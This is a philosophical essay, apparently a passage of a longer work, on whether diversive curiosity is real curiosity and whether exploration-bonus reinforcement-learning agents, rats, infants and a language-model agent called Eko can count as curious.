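The psychologist Reinhard Pekrun tried to include diversive curiosity by broadening the idea of an information gap. Ady and colleagues quote his 2019 proposal that a gap can lie between what a person knows and the "expanded knowledge that could be gained by unspecific exploration". Noordewier (2020) also describes gaps that range from specific to "wide-ranging or diversive". Ady and colleagues do not adopt Pekrun's broader idea, partly because several writers doubt that diversive curiosity is curiosity.

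Another weakness of the wider gap is that everyone always has one, even people who aren't curious about anything, because everyone could learn more by exploring. Pekrun adds that a curious person must feel an urge to close the gap and a sense that she can. The urge then distinguishes curious people from others, but the bored woman's urge is to be entertained, and a film she had seen and half forgotten would satisfy it just as well.

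One can also deny that curiosity always involves a question. Dover (2023), in *Two Kinds of Curiosity*, argues that the usual philosophical models miss a form she calls erotic curiosity. Its object matters to the inquirer emotionally as well as intellectually, and Dover compares this curiosity to erotic love as Plato describes it in the *Symposium*. For instance, someone who has just fallen in love may want to know the other person without having a list of questions whose answers would satisfy that curiosity.

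Haziza could answer that the lover has many questions and that each answer raises more. Dover's view seems more natural here, because learning where the other person went to school may answer one question without making the lover any less curious about them. But even if Dover is right that curiosity doesn't always need a question, that gives little reason to think that the bored woman's search for stimulation is curiosity. A lover cares about one person in particular, whereas the woman would be content with almost any book.

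### Curiosity as an urge to investigate

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defended the question-directed account in 2018 and 2021. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* drops the question. In this theory, curiosity is an urge to act in ways that tend to bring knowledge, and it works as follows:

1. An animal meets something, and groups of neurons that stand for the different things it might be, or for what might happen next, compete with one another. Evidence builds up activity in each group. If one of them reaches a threshold, the animal recognizes the thing or forms a prediction.
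2. A separate group becomes more active when recognition fails. If it reaches its threshold first, it signals ignorance.
3. The signal sets off urges to look, approach, sniff or handle the thing, before the animal has made any decision.
4. The brain predicts what these actions will lead to and makes them seem more or less attractive. The animal can then weigh them against other motives, such as fear.
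5. Learning is rewarding, and it weakens the signal, so the urge fades.

Carruthers illustrates the start of this process with a female chimpanzee who hears the highest-ranking male threaten an adolescent. She expects the highest-ranking male to win and pays no further attention. When the second-ranking male threatens the highest-ranking one, neither possible outcome clearly wins the competition in her brain, so she looks up and watches.

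Carruthers gives several reasons for leaving out the question. A rat in a new maze gradually becomes less curious as it learns the layout, but a simple question seems to be either answered or not. If someone asks "what is near here?" and hears that there is a church a block away, she has her answer. If the rat's curiosity were a question like this, any fact about the maze should satisfy it. Carruthers considers the reply that a person can mean something more specific by the question. A visitor who asks it at lunchtime wants to hear about restaurants and cafés, and her friend can answer more or less fully.

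He also asks how a creature could weigh a question against other things it wants. A cake can seem good and an approaching bear bad, but it is unclear what it would mean for the question "what will the bear do?" to seem good or bad. A person who is both curious about the bear and afraid of it has to weigh her curiosity against her fear somehow. In the motoric theory, she does this by comparing how attractive it seems to stay and watch with how attractive it seems to run.

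Carruthers accepts that an observer can describe the rat's urges as an implicit question, "what is around here?" But he thinks this description explains nothing, because the signal of ignorance, the urge and the reward already account for what the rat does.

If Carruthers is right, curiosity doesn't need a question, and an animal can be curious while it explores a place without looking for anything in particular. But an episode of curiosity still begins with a signal of ignorance and ends with learning. Carruthers says that getting knowledge satisfies curiosity, even if the animal doesn't represent knowledge as its goal. The woman in the bookshop went in because she had an hour to fill, which is not a signal of ignorance. She may become curious when she sees a strange cover, but her boredom came first and had another cause.

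### What satisfies a curious person

A second argument against counting diversive curiosity as curiosity does not depend on questions. Only knowledge satisfies curiosity, but stimulation satisfies a bored person even if she learns nothing. If what satisfies a desire determines which desire it is, a bored person's desire is not curiosity.

Haziza supports the claim about knowledge with examples from ordinary speech. It sounds incoherent to say "I know who won the game, but I'm curious who won the game." Belief is not enough to satisfy curiosity, because someone who believes, but doesn't know, that her lottery ticket has lost can still be curious about the result. By contrast, it makes sense to say "I know what is on every channel, and I'm still bored."

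His full definition has three further conditions. A curious person wants knowledge for its own sake, so an employee who counts the stairs in a building only because her boss told her to is not curious about the number. A curious person also wants knowledge she doesn't yet have. And a stronger desire may override her curiosity, as when she wants to know what is in a box but has learned that knowing will kill her.

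Haziza's definition requires wanting the knowledge for its own sake, which rules out some desires to know that come from boredom. Suppose the woman in the bookshop reads a detective story to fill the hour. If she wants to know who did it only because finding out passes the time, she isn't curious by his definition. If she also starts to care about the answer itself, she is curious, because he allows a desire to have both kinds of reason.

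Haziza argues that someone who is curious to do something, such as try a dessert or meet the new neighbours, wants to do it in order to know the answer to some question. If he is right, such cases don't support the idea of diversive curiosity. "I'm curious to ask Ann about her work" sounds natural, but "I'm curious to go to sleep" sounds odd unless the speaker expects something like a strange new experience every time. In another of his examples, Ann is curious to see a friend's painting. Once she has seen it, she may want to see it again for pleasure, but she is no longer curious to see it.

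The same test excludes the search for stimulation as such. "I'm curious to kill an hour" sounds odd, while "I'm curious to see what's on television" does not. But someone could ask "what is it like?" about almost any new experience, so on Haziza's view much of what bored people do may involve some curiosity. That curiosity could explain why a student left alone with a shock button presses it once, but not why she presses it a hundred times.

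The argument from speech is limited because all Haziza's examples are about being curious who, why, or to do something. They are good evidence about specific curiosity, but they can't show that it is the only kind. Phillips quotes the geographer John K. Wright, who regretted in 1947 that people use the same word for monkeys, small children and gossips as for astronomers. Phillips concludes that there is no essential curiosity, only different curiosities in different times and places. Anyone who agrees will not expect all curiosity to be satisfied in the same way.

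Golman and Loewenstein's bird-watcher is a harder case. She sets out hoping to come across something worth wondering about, and an answer can't satisfy that wish until she has a question. Someone who insists that only answers satisfy curiosity has to say that she isn't curious until she sees the bird. That position is consistent, but it describes her rather badly.

### Is boredom enough?

The third argument appeals to simplicity. Everyone accepts that people get bored and that boredom makes them look for something else to do. If boredom explains why the woman goes into the bookshop and picks up whatever catches her eye, a second motive called diversive curiosity adds nothing to the explanation. *Boredom and curiosity* gives an account of this kind, in which boredom makes a person leave a place that gives her too little information.

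Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* reports a similar view from Loewenstein, who rejects the old idea that boredom and curiosity are opposite ends of one scale. He says boredom signals that part of the brain isn't being used well, like the tingling in a foot that someone has sat on for too long. Moving the foot in almost any direction stops the tingling.

Boredom alone can explain a bored person's preference for unfamiliar things. Familiar things are usually less stimulating, so someone who wants stimulation will tend to choose unfamiliar ones even if she has no interest in learning about them. This preference therefore doesn't undermine the argument that diversive curiosity isn't curiosity, which is strong as long as she really is bored.

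The argument is much weaker for people who look for new questions when they aren't bored. A bird-watcher may go out on a busy day because she enjoys finding things to identify. Golman and Loewenstein add baseball fans who want new statistics and wine drinkers who learn to tell similar wines apart. They also cite experiments in which people preferred surroundings that seemed likely to raise new questions and help to answer them. Neither boredom nor a gap in knowledge that the person has already noticed explains these preferences.

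The argument from boredom therefore applies to diversive curiosity in the older sense, the search for stimulation for its own sake. Calling that search curiosity only gives a second name to what bored people do. Diversive curiosity in the newer sense can more reasonably be called curiosity, because the person wants something that only learning can provide.

### Rats and infants

A definition of curiosity strict enough to exclude a bored human may also exclude animals and infants that most people would call curious.

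| View | What a curious creature needs | Can rats and young infants be curious? |
|---|---|---|
| Berlyne | Discomfort from missing information | Yes |
| Inan | A concept of something unknown, and interest in it | Not in the full sense, though perhaps in a primitive one |
| Whitcomb and Friedman | A desire-like attitude towards a question | Yes, if they can represent simple questions |
| Haziza | A desire to come to know something | Yes, if they can detect that they lack knowledge |
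| *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* | A signal of ignorance that sets off investigation | Yes, and possibly insects too |

Berlyne could deny that diversive exploration is curiosity without denying curiosity to any animal, because he thought curiosity motivated some of each species' behaviour and other motives the rest. He found specific exploration throughout the animal studies of his day. Rats were more likely to approach and sniff an object they had never seen than one they had met a few minutes before. Infants of eight weeks preferred a moderately complex chequerboard, while infants of 20 weeks preferred one with 24 squares on each side.

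The desire-to-know view seems to require more of an animal, because a rat that desires to know what is around it appears to need some idea of knowing. Scientists dispute whether even monkeys can represent their own states of mind. Yet Carruthers points out that monkeys and pigeons will give something up to learn in advance whether a reward is coming, even though they can't affect the reward. He concludes that anyone who holds this view must either deny that such animals are curious or credit them with abilities for which there is no independent evidence. Friedman used a similar argument for the question-directed account.

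Haziza accepts neither option. He notes that people say a cat wants to look out of the window, which is already a desire about the cat's own perception. If everyday descriptions justify calling the cat curious, they also justify saying that it wants to see or know things. He adds that a curious animal must somehow detect what it doesn't know, or it could not start looking for information or stop when it has found it. In his view, an animal that can detect a lack of knowledge and reliably remedy it can desire knowledge without having a concept of knowledge.

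This lets rats and infants count as curious, but it does so by setting a low standard for what a creature can desire. A thermostat also detects whether a room is warm and reliably makes it warm, but few people would say that it desires warmth. Haziza could answer that a thermostat has no desires at all, but then he needs another way to tell which creatures do.

The question-directed account doesn't require a creature to have the concept of knowledge, but it does require something like the concepts "what", "where", "when" and "who". Carruthers thinks this is a significant demand. Bees make exploratory flights around the hive before they start to forage, and learn the landscape gradually. To explain this with a question, one would have to suppose that the bee asks something like which nearby landmarks are good enough to navigate by. He finds it unlikely that a bee, or even a rat, has a thought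 that complex. A bored human may well be able to ask "what is there here?", and that loose question might make her curious, but it is much less plausible that a simple animal asks it. His own theory doesn't require such questions, and he sees no objection in principle to extending curiosity even to insects, though he says he knows of no evidence that insects and mammals explore by similar mechanisms.

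Only Inan clearly accepts that animals and infants may not be curious. He thinks people may have been wrong to call them curious, because curiosity may require an awareness of one's own ignorance that they lack. He softens this with the example of a caveman who has no language and has lost his axe. If the caveman can represent both the axe and places, he might combine them into a thought like "the location of Axe", which might irritate him enough to make him search. Inan says some people may prefer to call this "proto-curiosity", and animals and infants may have it too.

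Inan is firmer about whether animals and infants can be curious about reasons and causes. A dog may be upset when its owner treats it badly, and an infant may be surprised that its mother's milk tastes different, but Inan finds it extremely implausible that either is curious about why. Ady and colleagues think Inan's conclusions about animals and young children are hasty, since scientists still know very little about what concepts children have before they can talk, and a creature may have a concept that it has no way to communicate.

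Even the most generous of these accounts doesn't clearly count an animal as curious if it wants only a change. A rat that explores a new maze can count as curious for Berlyne, Haziza and Carruthers, because it doesn't yet know the maze. A rat that has spent weeks in a bare cage and runs out as soon as the door opens may only be escaping the cage. On these views, it would become curious when it met something outside that it didn't recognize.

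## Does that denial exclude bonus-driven agents?

The doubts about diversive curiosity, combined with what the usual bonuses reward, give a short argument:

1. Bonus-driven agents have only diversive curiosity.
2. Diversive curiosity is not curiosity.
3. Therefore, bonus-driven agents are not curious.

Anyone who accepts the first two statements has to accept the third, provided that "diversive curiosity" means the same thing in both. The case against calling it curiosity is strong for the older sense, the bored woman's search for stimulation, and weak for the newer one, the bird-watcher's interest in learning something new. Bonus-driven agents don't closely match either sense. They aren't looking for anything in particular, but they aren't relieving boredom, and only some of them get their bonus for learning.

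### Accepting the conclusion

The simplest response is to agree that these agents aren't curious. Ady and colleagues come close to this when they call the behaviour that bonuses produce conceptually unlike curiosity. If they are right, engineering papers use "curiosity" as a label, much as people call a computer's storage "memory" without expecting it to work like human memory.

Ady and colleagues don't say outright whether the denial excludes bonus-driven agents. They treat "curiosity" as an umbrella term for many kinds of information seeking, and they describe bonuses as methods inspired by curiosity that serve a different purpose. A bonus can keep an agent near the edge of what it has explored, where a random action may take it somewhere new. It also makes the agent visit each state often enough to average out chance results. Specific curiosity suits a learner in a world so large that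 it has to choose which information to seek. An engineer who wants only the benefits of a bonus doesn't need to call it curiosity.

They also point out that novelty bonuses and curiosity combine differently with ordinary reward. An algorithm usually adds the bonus to the task reward, so more of either makes an action more attractive. In people, according to a review by Gruber and Ranganath that they quote, the effects of reward and curiosity aren't additive, and reward can weaken curiosity. This is a poor reason to exclude the agents, because a designer could easily write a formula in which a large task reward reduces the bonus, and that change alone would not turn the bonus into curiosity.

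Calling a robot curious can mislead people, who may expect it to lose interest once it has an answer, or to accept a spoken answer instead of looking for itself. A count-based agent does neither. Amayuelas and colleagues want to reserve the word partly for reasons like this. They argue that loose use makes it impossible to state what current systems still lack, while strict use has little downside, because researchers can say which conditions a system meets.

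### Agents that look for one thing

The claim that bonus-driven agents have only diversive curiosity is plausible for agents whose bonuses come from visit counts, forward models or random network distillation, but it is false of bonus-driven agents in general. An agent that gets its bonus for information about which of two boxes holds a key is looking for one particular thing, and so is a policy that works out the hidden code in Mastermind.

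People are often curious about questions that someone else chose, so a defender of the argument can't rule out curiosity just because a designer chose the question about the key. Ady and colleagues describe one of the most common laboratory tests, in which an experimenter asks a trivia question and sees whether people will pay a token, break the seal on an envelope or wait to get the answer. The experimenter's choice of question doesn't make a participant who pays any less curious.

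People do differ from such an agent in which questions attract them. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, the second of her Locke Lectures, reports that people are usually most curious about trivia questions when they are about half sure of the answer, and less curious when they are confident or have no idea. Suppose that one question has two equally likely answers, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and another has 16, which is 4 bits. An agent with a bonus for information about the answers would get four times as large a bonus for settling the second question, while people would tend to be more curious about the first. Although the agent ranks questions differently from people, it still looks for an answer.

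### Curiosity without a question

The claim that diversive curiosity is not curiosity is also open to challenge, since many scientists use the word broadly. *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues) counts reactive orienting as a fundamental form of curiosity. Reactive orienting is a response to momentary novelty or surprise, as when an animal turns towards a strange noise. On this usage, an agent that heads for new or surprising things looks like a good candidate for curiosity. But Berlyne would have called the animal's response specific exploration, because the animal has already met something it doesn't understand. So the broad usage doesn't clearly cover diversive cases, such as a person who just wants to fill an hour.

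Another broad definition comes from the philosophy of creativity. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard argues that creativity requires curiosity, which she defines as a motivation to pursue epistemic goods, such as truth, knowledge and understanding. She compares two carpenters who each build a dollhouse, one by following a plan from a library book and the other by starting with a vague idea and working out the rest as she goes. Only the second is creative, because only she is exploring. If creativity requires curiosity, the second carpenter is curious even though she couldn't have said in advance what she would find out.

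By this definition, an agent whose bonus measures learning more plausibly counts as curious than one whose bonus measures unfamiliarity, because random pictures can be unfamiliar without helping the agent predict what comes next.

Amayuelas and colleagues' definition makes this contrast more exact. A curious system must predict its environment and choose actions by what it expects to learn. It must also improve its predictions through what it observes during the current episode, and keep the improvement after the observations are no longer in front of it. Only what they call open-ended curiosity also requires the system to choose for itself what to investigate. The other conditions require neither a particular question nor boredom.

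Amayuelas and colleagues use the conditions to exclude language models that merely sample varied text, but the conditions also apply to older agents. One such agent learned to play *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. Its forward model predicts the result of each action and trains as the agent plays. The prediction errors influence which actions the agent takes, and Amayuelas and colleagues accept prediction error as one measure of where learning is likely. The network's weights retain what it has learned. This agent therefore seems to meet the conditions, at least until its designers stop the training and its predictions stop improving.

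A count-based agent doesn't meet the definition, because a table of visit counts doesn't predict anything. Random network distillation doesn't meet it either, because its predictor doesn't predict the results of actions. The definition therefore counts an agent that can get stuck at a noisy TV as curious, but not the agent that outscored the average human player in *Montezuma's Revenge*. This isn't a contradiction, since being good at exploring and being curious may be different things, but it does show that a definition built on prediction includes some bonus-driven agents and excludes others.

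### Neither bored nor asking

A less generous response is that the agents don't even have diversive curiosity. In the older sense of the term, exploration is diversive if it begins when stimulation is too low and ends when there is enough. The usual bonus-driven agents neither start nor stop exploring for these reasons. On this view, they lack diversive curiosity in the older sense, which is the sense in which it is most plausible that diversive curiosity isn't curiosity.

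Even if novelty-seeking agents have neither specific nor diversive curiosity, it follows that they have no curiosity only if every form of curiosity is one or the other. Berlyne divided exploration by whether the animal needs missing information or more stimulation, and some exploration doesn't obviously fit either category. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* mentions that animals may sometimes wander at random, picking up information and attending to anything new, and contrasts this with targeted searches for information that bears on their needs. An animal that wanders like this need not be bored or have noticed that it lacks any information. A novelty-seeking agent does something similar, except that it learns to steer towards what is new instead of coming across it by chance. The argument that these agents have no curiosity therefore fails, though this doesn't show that they are curious.

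### Rats in a new maze

If exploring without a particular object is enough to exclude an agent, it may exclude rats too. Infant rats in an unfamiliar maze run up and down the corridors and sniff in the corners, and they don't appear to be looking for anything in particular.

Some of this behaviour closely resembles what a bonus produces. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, describes experiments in which rats explored Y- or T-shaped mazes. A rat that had just explored the left arm usually chose the right one next, even if it had never been fed outside its cage and so had no reason to expect food. This preference largely disappeared when both arms soon led to the same spot, so the rats were avoiding a familiar place and not just a repeated turn. A count-based bonus for places would have the same effect. Nagel suggests that the habit helps foraging animals because food is more likely to have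 appeared in a place the longer they have been away from it. Sutton's bonus, which grows with the time since the agent last tried an action, has a similar rationale.

A defender of the argument could say that the rat's exploration is specific after all, because the rat has come across a maze it doesn't know yet. But the same is true of an agent in a new maze, so anyone who counts only the rat as curious has to find some other difference between them.

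The benefits of exploring don't distinguish animals from bonus-driven agents, since early exploration can help both later. Nagel reports an experiment in which a noisy remote-controlled car chased rats around an arena with a hidden escape route. Rats that had grown up with toys and tunnels found the way out within three minutes, while rats from plain cages didn't. Early exploration also helped the *Super Mario Bros.* agent, which explored new levels faster than one that started from scratch.

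It also isn't enough to show that the rat explores for the sake of exploring. Rats that have gone 24 hours without food will explore fresh bedding before they eat, and octopuses handle plastic toys as often when they are full as when they are hungry, so hunger doesn't explain the behaviour. But an agent that learns from its bonus alone also explores without any other reward.

The comparison with rats does not refute the argument for someone who doubts that rats are curious. In *Curiosity and Ignorance*, Inan says that awareness of one's own ignorance arouses curiosity, which, if strong enough, causes a desire to know, to understand or to have new experiences. A rat may lack this awareness, and a table of visit counts does not amount to it. Inan can therefore consistently deny that either rats or agents are curious.

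Haziza can't exclude rats so easily, because he argues that behaviour that justifies calling an animal curious also justifies saying that it wants to know something. The same reasoning might extend to an agent that systematically tries every door in a building. It is much less convincing for an agent that jumps back and forth over a skull it has encountered many times, because we wouldn't think a person who did that still wanted to know something about the skull.

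### Surprise as a reward

Nagel's own account includes both rats and some reinforcement-learning agents. She argues that curiosity is a natural desire to gain knowledge, and that this desire can work without any idea of knowledge. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Animals learn mainly by correcting their predictions, so they gain knowledge when something violates their expectations.
2. Surprise can therefore serve as a reward, in the technical sense that an animal comes to value whatever leads to it.
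3. An animal with an appetite for surprise keeps putting itself where its predictions fail, and its learning keeps removing the failures. This contest between the two makes it learn faster than hunger and thirst alone would.
4. An appetite for surprise therefore amounts to a desire for knowledge, even in an animal that cannot think about its own mind.

Nagel explains why animals need this faster learning by comparing them with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess with reward only for winning. AlphaZero can see the whole board, and a game averages 40 moves per side, so it can learn from wins and losses alone. She calls such an agent "completely incurious", although it gains knowledge. Animals see only part of their surroundings, and food is rare among the many sights and smells they encounter. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* poses a similar problem. Nagel cites an estimate that random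 play would reach the first reward, a key, about once in 500,000 attempts, but she says that "curious" reinforcement learning does well at the game.

Nagel claims that these agents literally gain knowledge. Once training has settled on the best policy, the agent's value estimates are accurate. They stay the same because they are accurate, since any mistake would lead to an error that training would correct. Nagel counts such an estimate as knowledge because it depends on the truth in this way. On her account, AlphaZero has knowledge without curiosity, and an agent becomes curious when surprise itself is rewarding. It needs neither a question nor boredom, so it doesn't matter whether its curiosity is diversive or specific.

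White noise is the hardest case for this account. Nagel agrees with Schmidhuber that a curious agent should find a screen of random static as boring as a dark room, because it can learn nothing more about either. She says the static is unsurprising because a viewer has no particular expectations about the next picture.

An ordinary forward-model agent does not find static boring. One way to make Nagel's remark precise is to subtract the surprise that the agent should have expected on average:

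$$-\log_2 q(x) - H(q)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the probability the agent assigned to what it then observed, and $H(q)$ is the uncertainty in its prediction. For a screen with 1,000 equally likely pictures, the result is 10 − 10 = 0 bits, whichever picture appears. For a coin that the agent thinks will land heads 99% of the time, tails gives 6.64 − 0.08, or about 6.6 bits. A bonus equal to the error alone omits this subtraction, so the agent keeps getting a bonus for watching the static.

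In her lecture, Nagel suggests that agents rewarded for surprise will learn to give up small surprises, such as coin flips, for larger ones later. This is true only if the later surprises are large enough. Suppose a coin gives an agent a bonus of 0.25 per toss, as it does with a squared-error bonus, and a new corridor ten steps away would give 1 on the first visit, with the bonus halving on each later visit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ten tosses the agent would miss on the way are worth about 2.4 and everything the corridor offers is worth less than 1.8, so the agent does better to stay with the coin.

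Removing expected surprise solves the problem of static but creates another. Nagel cites the experiment in which students clicked pens that might or might not give a shock, and takes it as evidence that unpredictability attracts people. A student who thinks a yellow pen is equally likely to give a shock or not expects 1 bit of surprise from a click and gets 1 bit. The formula therefore gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits of unexpected surprise, the same as for static, yet the students clicked the yellow pens more than the others.

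Nagel could answer that a pen stays live or dead, so a click teaches the student something that remains true, whereas a picture of static is gone at once. She does say that agents do better when they predict lasting features of the environment. But if that is her answer, the student's reward is the knowledge she gains, and surprise is only a rough sign of it.

This may be the best way to understand the account. Nagel compares curiosity with other motives that rely on signals in the brain to achieve more distant aims. An animal with a taste for sweetness may drink saccharin water, which doesn't nourish it, but the taste still has the job of getting it food. Similarly, an agent stuck at a noisy TV might be curious but misled, provided that its bonus has the job of producing knowledge. Natural selection could have given surprise that job in animals, whereas an agent's bonus gets its job from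 an engineer, who may care only about the final score. That isn't a clear difference, because Nagel thinks that animal curiosity also ultimately helps animals find food.

Her account fits count-based agents less well. She introduces artificial curiosity with the slogan "explore what surprises you", which she takes from Bellemare and colleagues' paper on pseudo-counts. But a count measures how often the agent has been somewhere, not how wrong its predictions were. A new corridor that looks exactly as expected earns the agent the full count-based bonus but should barely surprise it.

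### Six accounts and four cases

Apart from Nagel's, these accounts concern people and animals, so the verdicts below extend them to machines. The prediction-error agent has a forward model, and the grid-world agent is the one Ady and colleagues built to return to a "bookshop".

| Account of curiosity | Count-based agent | Prediction-error agent | Grid-world agent with a target | Rat in a new maze |
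|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitcomb and Friedman: an attitude towards a question | No: it has visit counts and no question | No: no answer ever satisfies it | Nearly: reaching the target ends the search, but the target is a place | Yes, if it can represent "what is around here?" |
| Inan: interest in something one has a concept of but doesn't know | No: a low count is not a concept of anything | No: it predicts outcomes but has no concept of what it doesn't know | No: a module hands it a location | Perhaps a primitive form |
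| Haziza: a desire to come to know | No: a count tracks visits, not knowledge | Doubtful: it detects errors but also seeks out errors it can't correct | No: its map is complete, so it has nothing to learn | Yes: it seems to detect what it doesn't know and explore until it does |
| Loewenstein: a gap that one notices in one's knowledge | No: nothing draws its attention to a gap | Doubtful: the error appears only after the outcome is known | In form only: the module opens and closes the "gap" | Yes, if it notices that it doesn't know the maze |
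| *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*: signals of ignorance that prompt investigation | Partly: a low count is a crude signal of ignorance | Partly: error signals ignorance, but learning reduces the reward | No: a location sets off the search, and the agent learns nothing | Yes: the urge to explore fades as it learns the layout |
| Nagel: an appetite for surprise that serves to gain knowledge | Doubtful: it seeks rarity, not surprise | Yes, though noise can mislead it | No: nothing in its world surprises it | Yes |

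The grid-world agent gets the most uneven results. It behaves more like a curious reader than the other two agents do, but it can't gain knowledge, so it fails on accounts that define curiosity in terms of knowledge. A version that had to learn its own map, and whose targets held information, would do better on several rows without behaving very differently.

The prediction-error agent does not match the motoric theory. In that theory, the reward comes from learning, but this agent gets its reward for making errors, so learning takes the reward away. A bonus for reducing error, which some designers already use, comes closer to the theory.

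The timing of the bonus also matters. An animal's signal of ignorance comes before it investigates, but an agent usually gets its bonus after it has acted. A count-based agent that checks the counts for its possible actions before choosing one would therefore fit the theory better than one that checks the count only after acting.

### Machines without a bonus

Even if the argument excluded every bonus-driven agent, it would not show that machines can't be curious. Brainard concludes that the large language models available in 2023, such as GPT-4, lacked curiosity, but she doesn't think this is simply because they are artificial. Brains are physical too, and she sees no obvious reason why an artificial system couldn't do what a brain does.

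Newer systems make the question harder to answer. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected a language-model coding assistant to a body on a simulated island and left it there for 30 hours with no task and no bonus. Over 13 such runs, the agents, which they call Eko, built towers, drew patterns with blocks and invented versions of bowling and basketball.

Some of the agents' behaviour looks like specific curiosity. One agent noticed that a block travelled unusually far when it threw the block while jumping. It hypothesised that the block took on the thrower's speed, predicted that a throw made while falling would go less far, and tested this correctly predicted result. It recorded the result in its notes, which survived the hourly resets of its working memory. When the researchers erased every mention of the same throwing technique from another agent's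 notes, the time that agent took to land a block on the island's highest point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

This sequence, in which an agent puts a question into words, tests it and keeps the answer, is closer to specific curiosity than anything the agents did in *Montezuma's Revenge*. But the researchers gave Eko a file that described it as curious and easily bored, so it may have been acting out that description. The agents also sometimes accepted wrong answers. One concluded that a ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation had no aerodynamics.

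Amayuelas and colleagues would probably want more evidence. They object that language-model systems with a written memory often store what happened but have no part that scores predictions, so nothing directs them to the most informative action. They propose testing whether learning lasts by checking that prediction accuracy survives a reset that keeps the memory but not one that also wipes it. The erasure experiment with Eko is close to this test and gave the result they would hope for, but it doesn't show that Eko chose its experiments for what it would learn from them. Cloos and colleagues also leave open whether the agents experience anything, such as enjoyment or absorption.

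### What exclusion would settle

An agent that isn't curious might still want novelty. According to Berlyne and the philosophers who think curiosity requires a question, the bored woman in the bookshop isn't curious when she walks in, but she does want something. If bonus-driven agents have wants, the natural candidates are the things their bonuses measure, such as rare states or large errors, and the agents could want these without being curious. Someone who thinks these agents have no wants can deny that they are curious without taking a view on diversive curiosity. The exclusion argument therefore matters mainly to people who already accept that the agents have motives.

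Excluding bonus-driven agents wouldn't settle how much they learn either. On Nagel's account, AlphaZero gains knowledge without being curious, and a count-based agent could do the same. Excluding them also wouldn't help predict what they will do. If we know that an agent has a squared-error bonus, we can predict that it may stay with a coin, whether or not we call its motive curiosity.

Excluding a bonus-driven agent could affect whether we judge it creative. If Brainard is right that creativity requires curiosity, an agent that finds a strategy nobody had thought of is creative only if its motive counts as curiosity. An agent with a count-based bonus and one with a bonus for learning might then find the same strategy, but only the second could be creative.
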